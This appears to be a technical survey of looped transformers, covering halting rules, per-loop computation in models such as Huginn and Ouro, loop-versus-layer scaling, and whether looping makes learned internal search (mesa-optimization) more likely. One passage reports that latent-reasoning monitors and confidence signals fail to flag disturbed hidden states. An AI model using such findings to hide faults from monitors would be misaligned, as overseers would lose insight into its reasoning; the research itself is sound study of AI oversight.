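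Graves also tried to penalize the expected stopping time, treating each halting value as the chance of stopping at that loop. The networks learned to avoid this penalty by setting the first value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero and halting many loops later. The expected stopping time was then still close to one loop. The networks also made the numbers in the last state very large to make up for its tiny weight.

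The penalty τ strongly affects what a network learns. When computing the parity of up to 64 bits, a network without adaptive computation time had an error rate of almost 40%, while networks with a τ of 0.03 or less averaged below 5%. With intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits. With high values it hardly grew at all, and with some of the lowest it rose sharply once the input exceeded about 32 bits. The loop count therefore depends on the chosen penalty as well as the difficulty of the problem.

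### The first results with transformers

In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues tested the universal transformer on bAbI, a set of short stories with questions. The model averaged 2.3 loops per position on tasks that required one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. On the three-fact tasks, the standard deviation was 2.2, with many positions halting after one or two loops and a few running for much longer. The three-fact stories were also longer, so the number of facts wasn't the only difference between the tasks.

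They also used LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. People can guess this word only after reading several sentences. The measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Loops | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, fixed | 319 | 17% |
| 8, fixed | 202 | 18% |
| 9, fixed | 239 | 17% |
| learned halting, 8.2 on average | 142 | 19% |

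The models with eight and nine fixed loops show that the gain didn't come just from running longer. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting acts as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages overfitting. But the improvement in accuracy was small, and halting made machine translation slightly worse.

### A distribution over stopping times

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the average of states with a random choice of stopping time. The halting unit gives the probability of stopping now if the model hasn't stopped already, as in the gate from the first section. The values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 now mean a 20% chance of stopping at loop 1, 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% at loop 2 and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6% at loop 3. The remaining 22.4% goes to later loops. At test time, the model draws a stopping time from this distribution and gives its answer at that loop.

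The first term of the training loss is the average error of the model's answers across loops, weighted by the probability of stopping at each one. The second term penalizes the model when its distribution of stopping times differs from a preset one, in which every loop the model reaches has the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 0.2, the preset average is five loops. This penalty keeps some probability on every stopping time, so training continues to explore them all.

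Banino and colleagues tested the method in a small recurrent network on vectors of 96 elements. They trained the network to compute the parity of 1 to 48 bits and tested it on 49 to 96 bits. Its answers were almost all correct, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance. The average number of steps rose to about five, almost twice as many as in an earlier test with up to 64 bits, so the network was still combining many bits per step.

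PonderNet is less sensitive to its settings than adaptive computation time. With a preset average of ten steps, the networks still settled on about three, but they failed to learn parity when the preset average was close to one. More seriously, when Kuo and colleagues trained looped transformers on binary addition in this way, the distribution over loop counts often collapsed onto nearly a single value. They suggest this happens because a loop with a slightly higher stopping probability counts for more in training, so its answers improve and its probability rises further.

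### The exit gate of Ouro

The Ouro models use the same kind of distribution for every token, with a maximum of four loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write that learned exits tend either to collapse onto a few early loops or to overuse long runs, and they trace the overuse to a feedback effect. Later loops usually predict text better, so they gain probability, receive more training and improve again, until the gate always chooses the last loop. To prevent this, the first stage of training rewards spread-out distributions. For each token it minimizes

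Σ p(t) × loss(t) − β × H(p),

where p(t) is the probability of leaving at loop t, H(p) is the entropy of the distribution (largest when all four loops are equally likely) and β sets the strength of the reward.

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each loop they measure the improvement I, which is how much that loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't. The gate's target probability of continuing is

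1 / (1 + e^(−50 (I − 0.005))).

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and an improvement of 0.005 gives 0.5. The formula can't produce the targets near 0 that the paper describes for loops that no longer help, because even an improvement of 0 gives 0.44. A gate that matched its targets perfectly would therefore have at most a 56% chance of stopping at any one loop.

The signal is also greedy, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on whether the latest loop helped, not on whether further loops would. If a computation needed several loops before it improved the prediction, this signal would train the gate to stop before the benefit appeared.

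### Rules that need no training

Fan and colleagues choose the loop at which the model is most confident. They run the model for a maximum number of loops and, after each one, measure the probability it gives its most likely answer. This saves no computation, because the model has to run every loop before they can be compared. They can also choose one loop count for a whole batch of test questions of the same length, which uses more information than a single question provides.

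A version that needs less computation stops at the first loop where confidence passes a threshold. Popescu and colleagues compared rules like this with learned gates on arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, modulo 23. All their models could run for up to six loops. Some were trained together with a gate, as in PonderNet. Others had no gate and used fixed training weights for the loops: 30% for the first, 30% of the remainder for the second, and so on.

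The models with fixed weights stopped when the best answer's score was far enough ahead of the second best, and they reached 98% accuracy after 1.5 loops on average. Gates trained under the matching preset distribution never reached 98%. A simple gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, and a larger one needed 3.6.

Popescu and colleagues then froze the models and fitted new gates to them. A new gate worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, but on a model trained jointly with a gate, it did no better than the original. The problem therefore lies mostly in the states that joint training produces. The gate sets how much each loop counts in training, and a loop that counts for little may never learn to give a good answer.

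Other rules stop when the state settles, for example when it moves less than a set distance in one loop. In one of the arithmetic models, this rule used an average of 5.8 of the six loops, and measuring the movement made it slower than running all six. The state kept moving long after the answer was right. A confidence rule on the same model stopped after 1.26 loops on average and made no errors. A state can also settle on a wrong answer.

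The results are closer on Ouro. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best simple rule on six benchmarks for each of the two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Many of the differences were small, and the best simple rule varied by benchmark.

Neither confidence nor the gate reliably shows when something has gone wrong inside the model. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that adding noise to Ouro's hidden states hardly changed the gate's average exit probability. With strong noise, the models' next-token predictions were more confident at every loop than in undisturbed runs, and they settled earlier. A rule that stops when confidence is high would therefore tend to stop sooner on a badly disturbed state.

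### Learning from sampled stopping times

In June 2026, Kuo and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that the model learns by trial and error. During training, the model samples a stopping time from its current distribution, and only the answer at that loop contributes to the loss. If the loss is lower than the recent average, training makes the stopping unit more likely to choose that loop count for similar inputs. Otherwise, training makes it less likely to. A small reward for spread-out distributions keeps the choice random. At test time, the model stops at the most probable loop.

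The models were trained on problems shorter than 20 symbols, with at most 20 loops, and tested on lengths from 20 to 60, with at most 30 loops. The table gives each model's accuracy when it uses its own stopping rule. The "random window" models were trained with a number of loops within five of the input length. In the test, they stopped when the number of loops equaled the input length.

| Task | Loops equal to length | Random window | Learned stopping |
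|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Dyck-1 (nested brackets) | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Listing distinct symbols | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Much of the benefit comes from training at varied loop counts, which makes the answer depend less on exactly when the model stops. The random window provides this benefit without teaching the model when to stop.

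The learned rule can fail, as it did on copying. Even with the best loop chosen in hindsight, the model would have been right only 43.2% of the time, just two points more than with the learned rule. The stopping rule had converged on a computation that doesn't extend to long inputs. The rule also depends on being rewarded for randomness. Without that reward, the model used a small, nearly constant number of loops on addition, and the best accuracy possible in hindsight fell from 45% to 12.5%.

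### Halting and memory in a Sudoku solver

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) tested adaptive computation time on very hard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles with 17 to 24 digits given. The model has one transformer layer with 3.2 million parameters, runs for at most 18 loops and fills in all 81 cells at once. Sapunov added *memory tokens*, which are extra positions that belong to no cell and start from learned vectors. Like padding, they give the loop somewhere to store intermediate results.

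Most of the first runs failed because of the halting unit's starting value. With ordinary settings, the unit starts at about 0.5, so every position halts after two loops. Only four of 13 runs got past this stage and solved more than 20% of the puzzles. Graves had recommended a starting value of about 0.73 to prevent long runs early in training. Sapunov instead started the unit at about 0.05, which lets the model run all 18 loops. With that change, all nine runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens succeeded.

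Sapunov's explanation is that a model can learn to stop earlier more easily than it can discover that more loops would help. But in the plotted training runs, which also had a ponder cost, the average number of loops fell from 18 to between five and seven within about ten training steps, and climbed again much later. So the low starting value helps, but not simply by keeping the model at full depth until it learns to stop.

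The ponder cost could also ruin training. One run that applied it in full from the beginning fell to 3.7 loops and 3.8% accuracy. When Sapunov phased it in over 20,000 steps, the model solved 57.0% of the puzzles with an average of 11.4 loops. Without the ponder cost, it solved just as many but used about 17 loops.

Without memory tokens, every run solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, whatever the starting value. With the low starting value, the model solved an average of 2.5% without memory tokens and 57.4% with eight. In a series of single runs with the ponder cost, more memory tokens let the model use fewer loops.

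| Memory tokens | Average loops | Puzzles solved | Position updates per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6 | 57.1% | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 58.0% | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.3 | 56.9% | 1,163 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 54.9% | 1,196 |

The last column is the number of loops times the number of positions. It rises slightly, so extra memory reduces the number of loops but not the total work. Sapunov notes that other looped architectures solve these puzzles without memory tokens, so the need for them is specific to this small model.

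Loops beyond the training maximum also helped. The model trained with a phased-in penalty got 52% of puzzles right after its usual 18 loops and 66% after 36, and its accuracy then declined slowly to 64% at 64 loops. The halting unit did not contribute to this gain, as it would have stopped the model after about 11 loops.

### How far this is from a halt state

A Turing machine stops when its rules lead it into a halt state, so nobody has to estimate the running time beforehand. The hand-built graph programs of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis have a termination flag that serves the same purpose.

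No general procedure can work out in advance how many steps will be enough. If one could do this for every program that eventually stops, we could run a program for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Graves makes a related point about finding the smallest number of steps a network needs, and uses the ponder cost as a practical substitute.

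Despite this impossibility, a model could still recognize that it has finished. In principle, a halting unit could learn to give values near zero until a flag appears and then a value near one. But adaptive computation time makes long runs difficult because it adds up these values and stops once the total reaches 0.99. If the unit gives a constant 0.05, the model stops at loop 20. For the model to run for 1,000 loops, the values have to average less than 0.001. PonderNet has a similar difficulty. If it has a 5% chance of stopping at each loop, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting past loop 100.

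Training does little to teach the halting unit to keep the model running past the cap on loops. Ouro's targets, the sampled losses of Kuo and colleagues, and Sapunov's ponder cost all come from runs within that cap, so no training example shows the benefit of a longer run. Only tests beyond the training range can therefore show that a model can extend its own loop budget.

| Experiment | Most loops in training | Loops in the test | Who or what set the test loops |
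|---|---|---|---|
| PonderNet on longer parity | 20 | about 5 on average | the halting unit |
| Kuo and colleagues | 20 | up to 30 | the stopping unit, below a cap |
| Sapunov | 18 | best result at 36 | the researcher |
| Bansal and colleagues' largest mazes | 30 | 2,000 | the researchers |

PonderNet ran for more steps on harder problems but stayed well within its training range. Kuo and colleagues come closest to showing a model that extends its own run. Over 60 loops, their stopping distribution for addition shifted towards higher loop counts as the numbers got longer. But they measured accuracy with a cap of 30 loops, one and a half times the training maximum, and the model got most of the longer additions wrong. The much larger extension on mazes worked because those networks reach a stable answer and keep it, so the researchers could choose any sufficiently large number of iterations.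 None of these experiments shows a model solving a problem because its own halting rule let it run many times longer than in training.

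## What do trained models compute in each loop?

In small models trained on tasks with known intermediate steps, successive loops usually carry out successive steps, and the number of loops used in training determines how many steps each loop carries out. Researchers haven't found a comparable sequence in looped language models. In these models, each loop mostly repeats the phases of an ordinary language model, and in several of them the state soon stops changing.

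Looping could help for two reasons. The shared block may learn one step of an algorithm, which each loop carries out. Or the loop may only imitate a deeper ordinary stack, so that a four-layer block looped eight times does what 32 separate layers would do, with fewer weights. We can't tell these explanations apart from test scores, but we might from where intermediate results appear. An algorithm that advances at a steady rate should leave its intermediate results in the state at regular intervals, while a deep stack could compute them at any depth.

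### Walking round a shuffled cycle

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations on a task where the correct node at every step is known. Sixteen numbered nodes form a single cycle, and the prompt lists the arrows between them in shuffled order. The model receives a start node and a number of hops H, from 1 to 15, and must name the node where the walk ends. If the arrows lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9. Training gives no feedback on the nodes in between.

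The main looped model runs a four-layer block eight times and has 3.2 million weights. The comparison model has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million weights, and does the same number of layer computations. A training run counts as a success if the model reaches 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

| Learning rate | 4 layers looped 8 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
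| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. The untied stack succeeds at the middle rate, so it can represent a solution. The looped model's advantage is that it learns a solution over a wider range of learning rates. The stack also succeeded in two of five runs at the highest rate when Sesodia and colleagues added feedback on the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24.

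Success also depends on total depth and how the loop divides it. At the highest learning rate, no model with eight or fewer layer computations solved the task. With 32 layer computations, blocks looped 4, 8 or 16 times succeeded in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block looped twice never did.

Besides sharing weights, the looped models differed from the others by having step embeddings and starting training with some weights at zero. Three of four runs succeeded without step embeddings, so these aren't essential, but the starting weights may have contributed to the looped models' advantage.

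The evidence is much weaker for longer walks, where the looped model's lead rests on a single run. On a cycle of 16 nodes, H hops forward lead to the same node as 16 − H hops backward, so no question needs more than eight steps. On a cycle of 32 nodes, 15 hops take 15 steps. After the same amount of training at the middle learning rate, the untied stack could handle only one hop on this harder task in each of three runs. The looped model could handle six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third.

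### A staircase of intermediate nodes

To see how the models reach their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained *probes*, linear classifiers that read a particular node from the state after a particular layer. As a control, they trained the same classifiers on shuffled labels. They counted a node as readable if the real probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above the control's. The table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk became readable, in one run of each kind.

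| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers looped 8 times, middle rate | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 32 separate layers, middle rate | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 32 separate layers with extra feedback, highest rate | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

Each loop is four layers long, so the looped model advances about one hop per loop, and its readable nodes form a staircase on a plot. In the untied stack, no nodes are readable for the first 25 layers, and then the whole walk appears within the next five, so the looped model isn't a compressed copy of this stack. The stack with extra feedback also forms a staircase, though with less even steps, so step-by-step computation doesn't require shared weights. But sharing weights seems to make this kind of computation easier to learn without the extra feedback.

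A probe can reveal information that the model never uses. Sesodia and colleagues therefore ran the looped model on two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. After a chosen loop, they copied the states at the answer position from the first run into the second, then ran the remaining loops. For six-hop walks, copying after the second loop was enough to make every answer in the second run match the first prompt in two of the three models shown. In the third model, the states had to be copied after the sixth loop to get the same result.

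The answer clearly depends on the copied states, but besides the donor's current node, they might contain its start node or a partly computed answer. A stricter test used a donor with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the model should have started from the donor's current node and walked the remaining hops along its own cycle rather than the donor's. Only one of five models gave the resulting answer more often than chance, and it did so at most 19% of the time. The state seems to hold more than the current node, so the trained loop is less tidy than the hand-built programs of Giannou and colleagues.

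### The loop budget sets the size of a step

The number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the model has. For eight-hop walks, a two-layer block looped 16 times took about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. In the third run, six of the seven intermediate nodes never became readable, yet the model answered 99% of the questions correctly. A four-layer block looped eight times also averaged about one hop per loop, although it needed two loops for the first hop and later made two hops in a single loop. An eight-layer block looped four times made several hops per loop.

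Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a more exact version of this relationship. In their main task, each input symbol is a permutation, a reordering of a few objects, and the model must output the combined effect of all the permutations so far at every position. After each loop, they measured how far the correct outputs extended from the start of the input. This distance grew at a nearly constant speed, which depended on the number of loops used in training. The table shows the results for permutations of four objects.

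| Training loops for n symbols | Symbols per loop needed to finish | Measured symbols per loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

These models work only as fast as their training requires. The exception was parity, where the model processed at least one symbol per loop even when it had enough loops to go more slowly.

Combining neighbours in pairs would need only about log₂ n loops. Zhang and colleagues trained models with roughly log₂ n + 3 loops, but the models still worked from left to right, at about two symbols per loop. For 32 symbols, accuracy averaged 69% after the eight loops this schedule allows. Running 16 loops raised it to 97%, because the later positions had time to finish, but running 48 lowered it to 78%. A model may therefore not learn a fast algorithm even when one provably exists.

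Circuit complexity didn't predict which problems were hard to learn either. One version of the task used all 120 permutations of five objects, and another used a subset of 60 that is equally hard by that measure. Models trained from scratch learned the smaller set in 8 of 22 runs and never learned the larger one. When training began with a long stage on pairs of permutations, models learned the larger set in all ten runs.

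Zhang and colleagues argue that weight tying steers models towards the left-to-right method, but their direct comparison only partly supports this. On 64 symbols, for permutations of four objects, a tied model scored 21% and an untied one 15% when both had 12 layer computations and the same number of weights. But an untied model with the same width as the tied one scored 26%.

### Huginn and Ouro

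Researchers have no list of correct intermediate states to compare with those of a looped language model. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, one of the best-studied looped language models, which has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. The looped state starts as random noise, and the block receives the input again on every loop.

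During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32, which gives 132 layers of computation. To save memory, they computed gradients through only the last eight loops. In an earlier attempt, the model had learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were equally good after one loop and after 32. The final model needed a different normalization and a lower learning rate.

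Huginn depends heavily on its loops. When it wrote out its steps, it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one loop and 34.8% with 32. The number of loops after which accuracy levels off varies with the task and the prompt. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy had almost levelled off after eight loops. On the ARC Challenge science questions, it levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 to 50. Huginn therefore benefits from more loops when it has more context to process.

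The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but cut the number to four after the training loss became unstable. In the table, MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems that the model answers with written reasoning.

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B on MMLU | Ouro 2.6B Thinking on OlympiadBench |
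|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and accuracy falls once the model runs more loops than its training maximum. The fall is much steeper on OlympiadBench, perhaps because small errors build up over a long written solution.

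In small experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested what kind of ability looping adds. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters that memorized made-up biographies stored about two bits per parameter, with or without loops. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer block looped four times reached 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for 12 separate layers and 35.1% for a six-layer block looped twice. As in the comparisons by Saunshi and colleagues, looping helps a model combine facts more than store them.

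### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

If Huginn solved a problem one step per loop, its state should contain intermediate results before the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), using arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 should appear before 7. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier state to see which tokens score highest. They also tried passing the state through Huginn's two output layers first.

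On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the model's token rankings during the first few loops. The final answer generally ranked higher, though in most examples the order reversed around loop 6. There was no clear stage at which the model had found the intermediate result but not yet the final answer.

The decoding method strongly affected what could be read from the hidden state. After the last layer of the looped block, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", but the same state produced digits when it went through the output layers first.

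Lu and colleagues also tested whether loops could replace written reasoning. When they told Huginn to give only the final answer, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and more loops, up to 256, didn't improve it further. When Huginn wrote out its steps, its accuracy was about 25% under the same strict scoring. The loops seem to help Huginn produce each part of a written solution, but they are a poor substitute for writing out the steps.

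Failing to find a sequence is weaker evidence, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because their tools might miss a subtle one. The hop experiments support this caution, since probes found the intermediate nodes in most runs, while the logit lens showed the current node loop by loop in only one run for each loop budget. Lu and colleagues trained no probes. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's random loop counts may also discourage a fixed number of steps per loop.

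### Loops that settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared the states of four models after each loop with their states after 128 loops. The difference shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop. In these three models, each layer in the block settled on its own state, so every further loop repeated the same cycle of states. The states of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

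Even in Huginn, not every token settles. Geiping and colleagues had noticed tokens whose states kept moving in orbits, and suggested that the model might use these orbits for arithmetic. Blayney and colleagues found that only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle on GSM8K questions without a system prompt. A long system prompt raised the share to 0.14%.

A settled state is a fixed point, so one more loop leaves it unchanged. Suppose the state is a single number x, and each loop replaces x with x/2 + 1. Starting from 0, x becomes 1, 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, x reaches exactly 2 at loop 12. A thousand more loops would use much more computation and leave x at 2.

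Once a looped language model's state settles, extra loops can't continue its reasoning about the current token, so the number of loops allowed is only an upper limit on useful computation. The model can still continue reasoning by writing a token and starting the loops again, because the new token changes its input.

A looped model can run a long algorithm before it reaches a fixed point. The SUBLEQ transformer reaches one when its end command starts repeating, and the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues stay at one after they have solved the maze. To tell whether a model runs such an algorithm, we need to check whether it takes more loops to settle on harder problems.

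Many standard measurements can't show what a trained model computes in each loop, as Zhang and colleagues found with 64 small looped models. The models' accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%, but skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong in any of the 50 models with enough solved examples to test. Similarity between successive loops didn't predict which models would generalize either. Near a fixed point, skipping a loop makes no difference and successive loops look alike, whatever the model did earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the loop at which each output stopped changing and measured how this number grew with input length. They didn't test Huginn or Ouro.

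The loops before the state settles also have a recognizable structure. Ordinary language models tend to mix information between positions, then build a representation of the meaning, and finally refine their prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop in Ouro and Parcae repeats stages like those of a whole ordinary model, while each loop in the converted Llama repeats the original model's middle stages. In Ouro, the early layers of a later loop move the state away from the form needed to predict a token, and the later layers restore that form.

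This looks more like revising a draft than like either of the original explanations. Huginn is less regular, and its attention spreads across positions in a way that matches no ordinary model the researchers know of. Probes answered science questions from its states with increasing accuracy for about ten loops, then stopped improving. These measurements only describe how attention spreads and how readable certain answers are, so an algorithm could still be running within the repeated stages.

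Stability also affects how models behave when they run more loops than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 loops and controlled how much of the old state each loop carried forward. With a factor of 0.25, prediction quality stayed constant over many more loops, but with a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. Settling keeps extra loops from making predictions worse, but they write that it may also restrict reasoning.

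### What a loop is worth against a layer

An extra loop costs as much computation as an extra block of layers, but improves prediction less. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference by training 116 language models with 20 layers of computation each. Some had 20 separate layers. The others had two separate layers at each end and a block in the middle that looped two, four or eight times. The prediction error fitted the formula

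loss = E + A (N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where N₁ is the number of weights used once, N₂ the number in the looped block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, running the same block again would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing.

The fitted value of φ was 0.46. A block looped four times is therefore worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks, but uses as much computation as four. By the same formula, the second loop adds 38% as much as a new block would, the third 28% and the fourth 23%. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

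The value of a loop also depends on the training method and the architecture. Computing gradients through only the last few loops, as in Huginn, lowered φ to 0.38. Passing several parallel copies of the state between loops raised φ to 0.65. These figures measure how well models predict text, so they may understate the benefit for reasoning tasks.

*Parcae* (2026) reports that its looped model matches the quality of ordinary models with up to twice as many parameters. It also finds that loops and data should increase together as the training budget grows. Each extra loop at test time helps less than the one before, and the total gain approaches a ceiling exponentially.

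Loops can also take up memory. *LoopCoder-v2* explains that the usual software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so four loops need four times as much storage. Zhu and colleagues found that when Ouro kept only the last loop's keys and values while writing its answer, its GSM8K score barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.85%. When it kept only the first loop's, the score fell to 18.7%. Later tokens therefore rely mainly on the final states of earlier ones.

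The newer Loopie models are larger but use fewer loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token, and one with 6 billion, 0.6 billion of them active. Both run each layer twice in a row instead of running the whole stack twice. In tests on the smaller model, this order overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

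Gao and colleagues argue that looped models should be compared with ordinary models that take the same resources to train. By that standard, the right comparison for Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model is an ordinary one with about 10 billion. They report that Loopie clearly beats ordinary models given the same training time on the same hardware. The larger Loopie runs its 27 layers twice, which gives 54 layers of computation per token. It does about 42% more arithmetic in its layers than the ordinary model it was designed to match, but it uses the hardware more efficiently because it has fewer layers to store. Huginn, Ouro and Loopie are all open releases, so their designs don't show whether any commercial model uses loops.

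## Do these results show that a network can run an open-ended search inside itself?

These results show this only in part. A looped transformer can run a search when a person supplies the program, as in Turkcan's Sudoku solver, and some trained networks run short searches of their own. But researchers have not yet shown a trained looped transformer that keeps searching for as long as a problem requires.

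### What a search needs

Many algorithms repeat a step without searching. The parity program keeps a single running answer and updates it at each bit, without trying alternatives. The models that follow a shuffled cycle one hop at a time have only one possible next step, because only one arrow leaves each node. A search has to generate candidates, score them, select among them, record what it has tried and detect when to stop. The Sudoku program does all of this, but looping accounts for only some of it.

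| Part of a search | In the Sudoku program | What looping contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | digits for an empty square | time to generate more of them |
| Score | whether a digit breaks a rule | nothing |
| Memory | the digits placed so far | a state of fixed size that lasts from loop to loop |
| Selection | keep a legal digit or go back | time to compare and revise |
| Stopping test | no empty squares left | a halting rule, if the design has one |

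A trained model would have to learn the rest, including how to organize its memory. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out that a search through a directed graph must keep track of the nodes it has visited, because the graph may contain cycles and dead ends. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, this record takes 1,000 bits, one for each node. A looped transformer's state has room for the record, but the architecture doesn't force the model to keep it.

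An *open-ended* search also takes as long as the problem requires. Two Sudoku puzzles of the same size can need very different amounts of backtracking, so a loop count based on input size alone isn't enough. The model needs a stopping test that works over long runs. In the earlier experiments, trained halting units never kept a model doing useful work far beyond its training range. Even with a reliable stopping test, the model's finite state would limit how much it could store.

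### Why training might produce a searching network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Producing good results isn't enough to make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization process, because the person who designed it did the optimizing.

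Their main argument is about where the work of finding good actions takes place. Training can tune a model's responses in advance, or it can produce a model that works out a response when it meets a new situation. They measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations that all need different policies. If the model does x bits of search in each situation, and building such a model costs training f(x) bits, the total for each situation is

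(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let P = 2,000 and f(x) = 10x, and suppose the model's computing power limits it to 50 bits of search. With five situations, a model that doesn't search gets 400 bits per situation, while one that uses all 50 bits of search gets 300 + 50 = 350. With 100 situations, the first gets 20 and the second gets 15 + 50 = 65. Search therefore helps when situations are varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

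They note in passing that x has a maximum because the learned algorithm "only has access to so much computational power". Looping can raise this maximum. If the model in the example could do 100 bits of search, its total for 100 situations would rise from 65 to 110.

Several of their other conditions also bear on looped models:

- **Recurrence.** Architectures that allow a wide range of computations, such as recurrent networks, "seem more likely to produce mesa-optimizers".
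- **Stored state.** A model that can save and recall intermediate results has "significantly more time to complete its computations".
- **Simplicity.** Weight sharing biases training towards simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. For a long maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a general program for finding paths.
- **Time.** A penalty on running time pushes training to work out rules of thumb in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that "neither a minimal-depth nor minimal-size boolean circuit" for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

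### Does looping make internal search more likely?

There is a fairly strong case that these results show a network can run an open-ended search inside itself. A looped transformer combines recurrence, a stored state, shared weights and extra computing time. It also suits search, which repeats the same steps of expanding and scoring. An untied stack has to learn those steps separately at every depth where it needs them. In the shuffled-cycle experiments, looped models learned to compute step by step over a wider range of learning rates than untied stacks did.

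The usual reply is that looping lets a network compute more but doesn't give it an objective. The SUBLEQ block, for example, has no built-in objective. A trained block does whatever lowered its training loss, which may not involve comparing alternatives. The maze networks, for instance, could have solved their mazes by filling in dead ends.

Some of the conditions in the 2019 paper also make search less likely in today's looped models. A ponder cost penalizes computation time, and a cap of four loops in effect does the same. Hubinger and colleagues add that gradient descent can find only what it can reach through gradual improvements. A search may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place, since generating candidates is of little use without a way to score them.

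The reply is right about what the theorems prove, but it doesn't refute the argument about likelihood. A search that needs 1,000 dependent steps can arise in a model that can loop 1,000 times, but not in one pass through 48 layers, however strongly training rewards it. Whether it does arise depends on the tasks and the training, so we need evidence from trained networks to find out.

Even a network that searches may not have a lasting goal. A path-finding routine could search for a route through one maze and have no goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but they acknowledge it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

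### How much search fits into 32 loops?

Suppose a planner has three choices at each of 20 moves, and only the final state shows whether a plan works. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, complete plans. If each position handles one node per loop, a looped transformer with 1,000 positions and 32 loops can examine at most 32,000 nodes of the search tree, or about one for every 109,000 plans.

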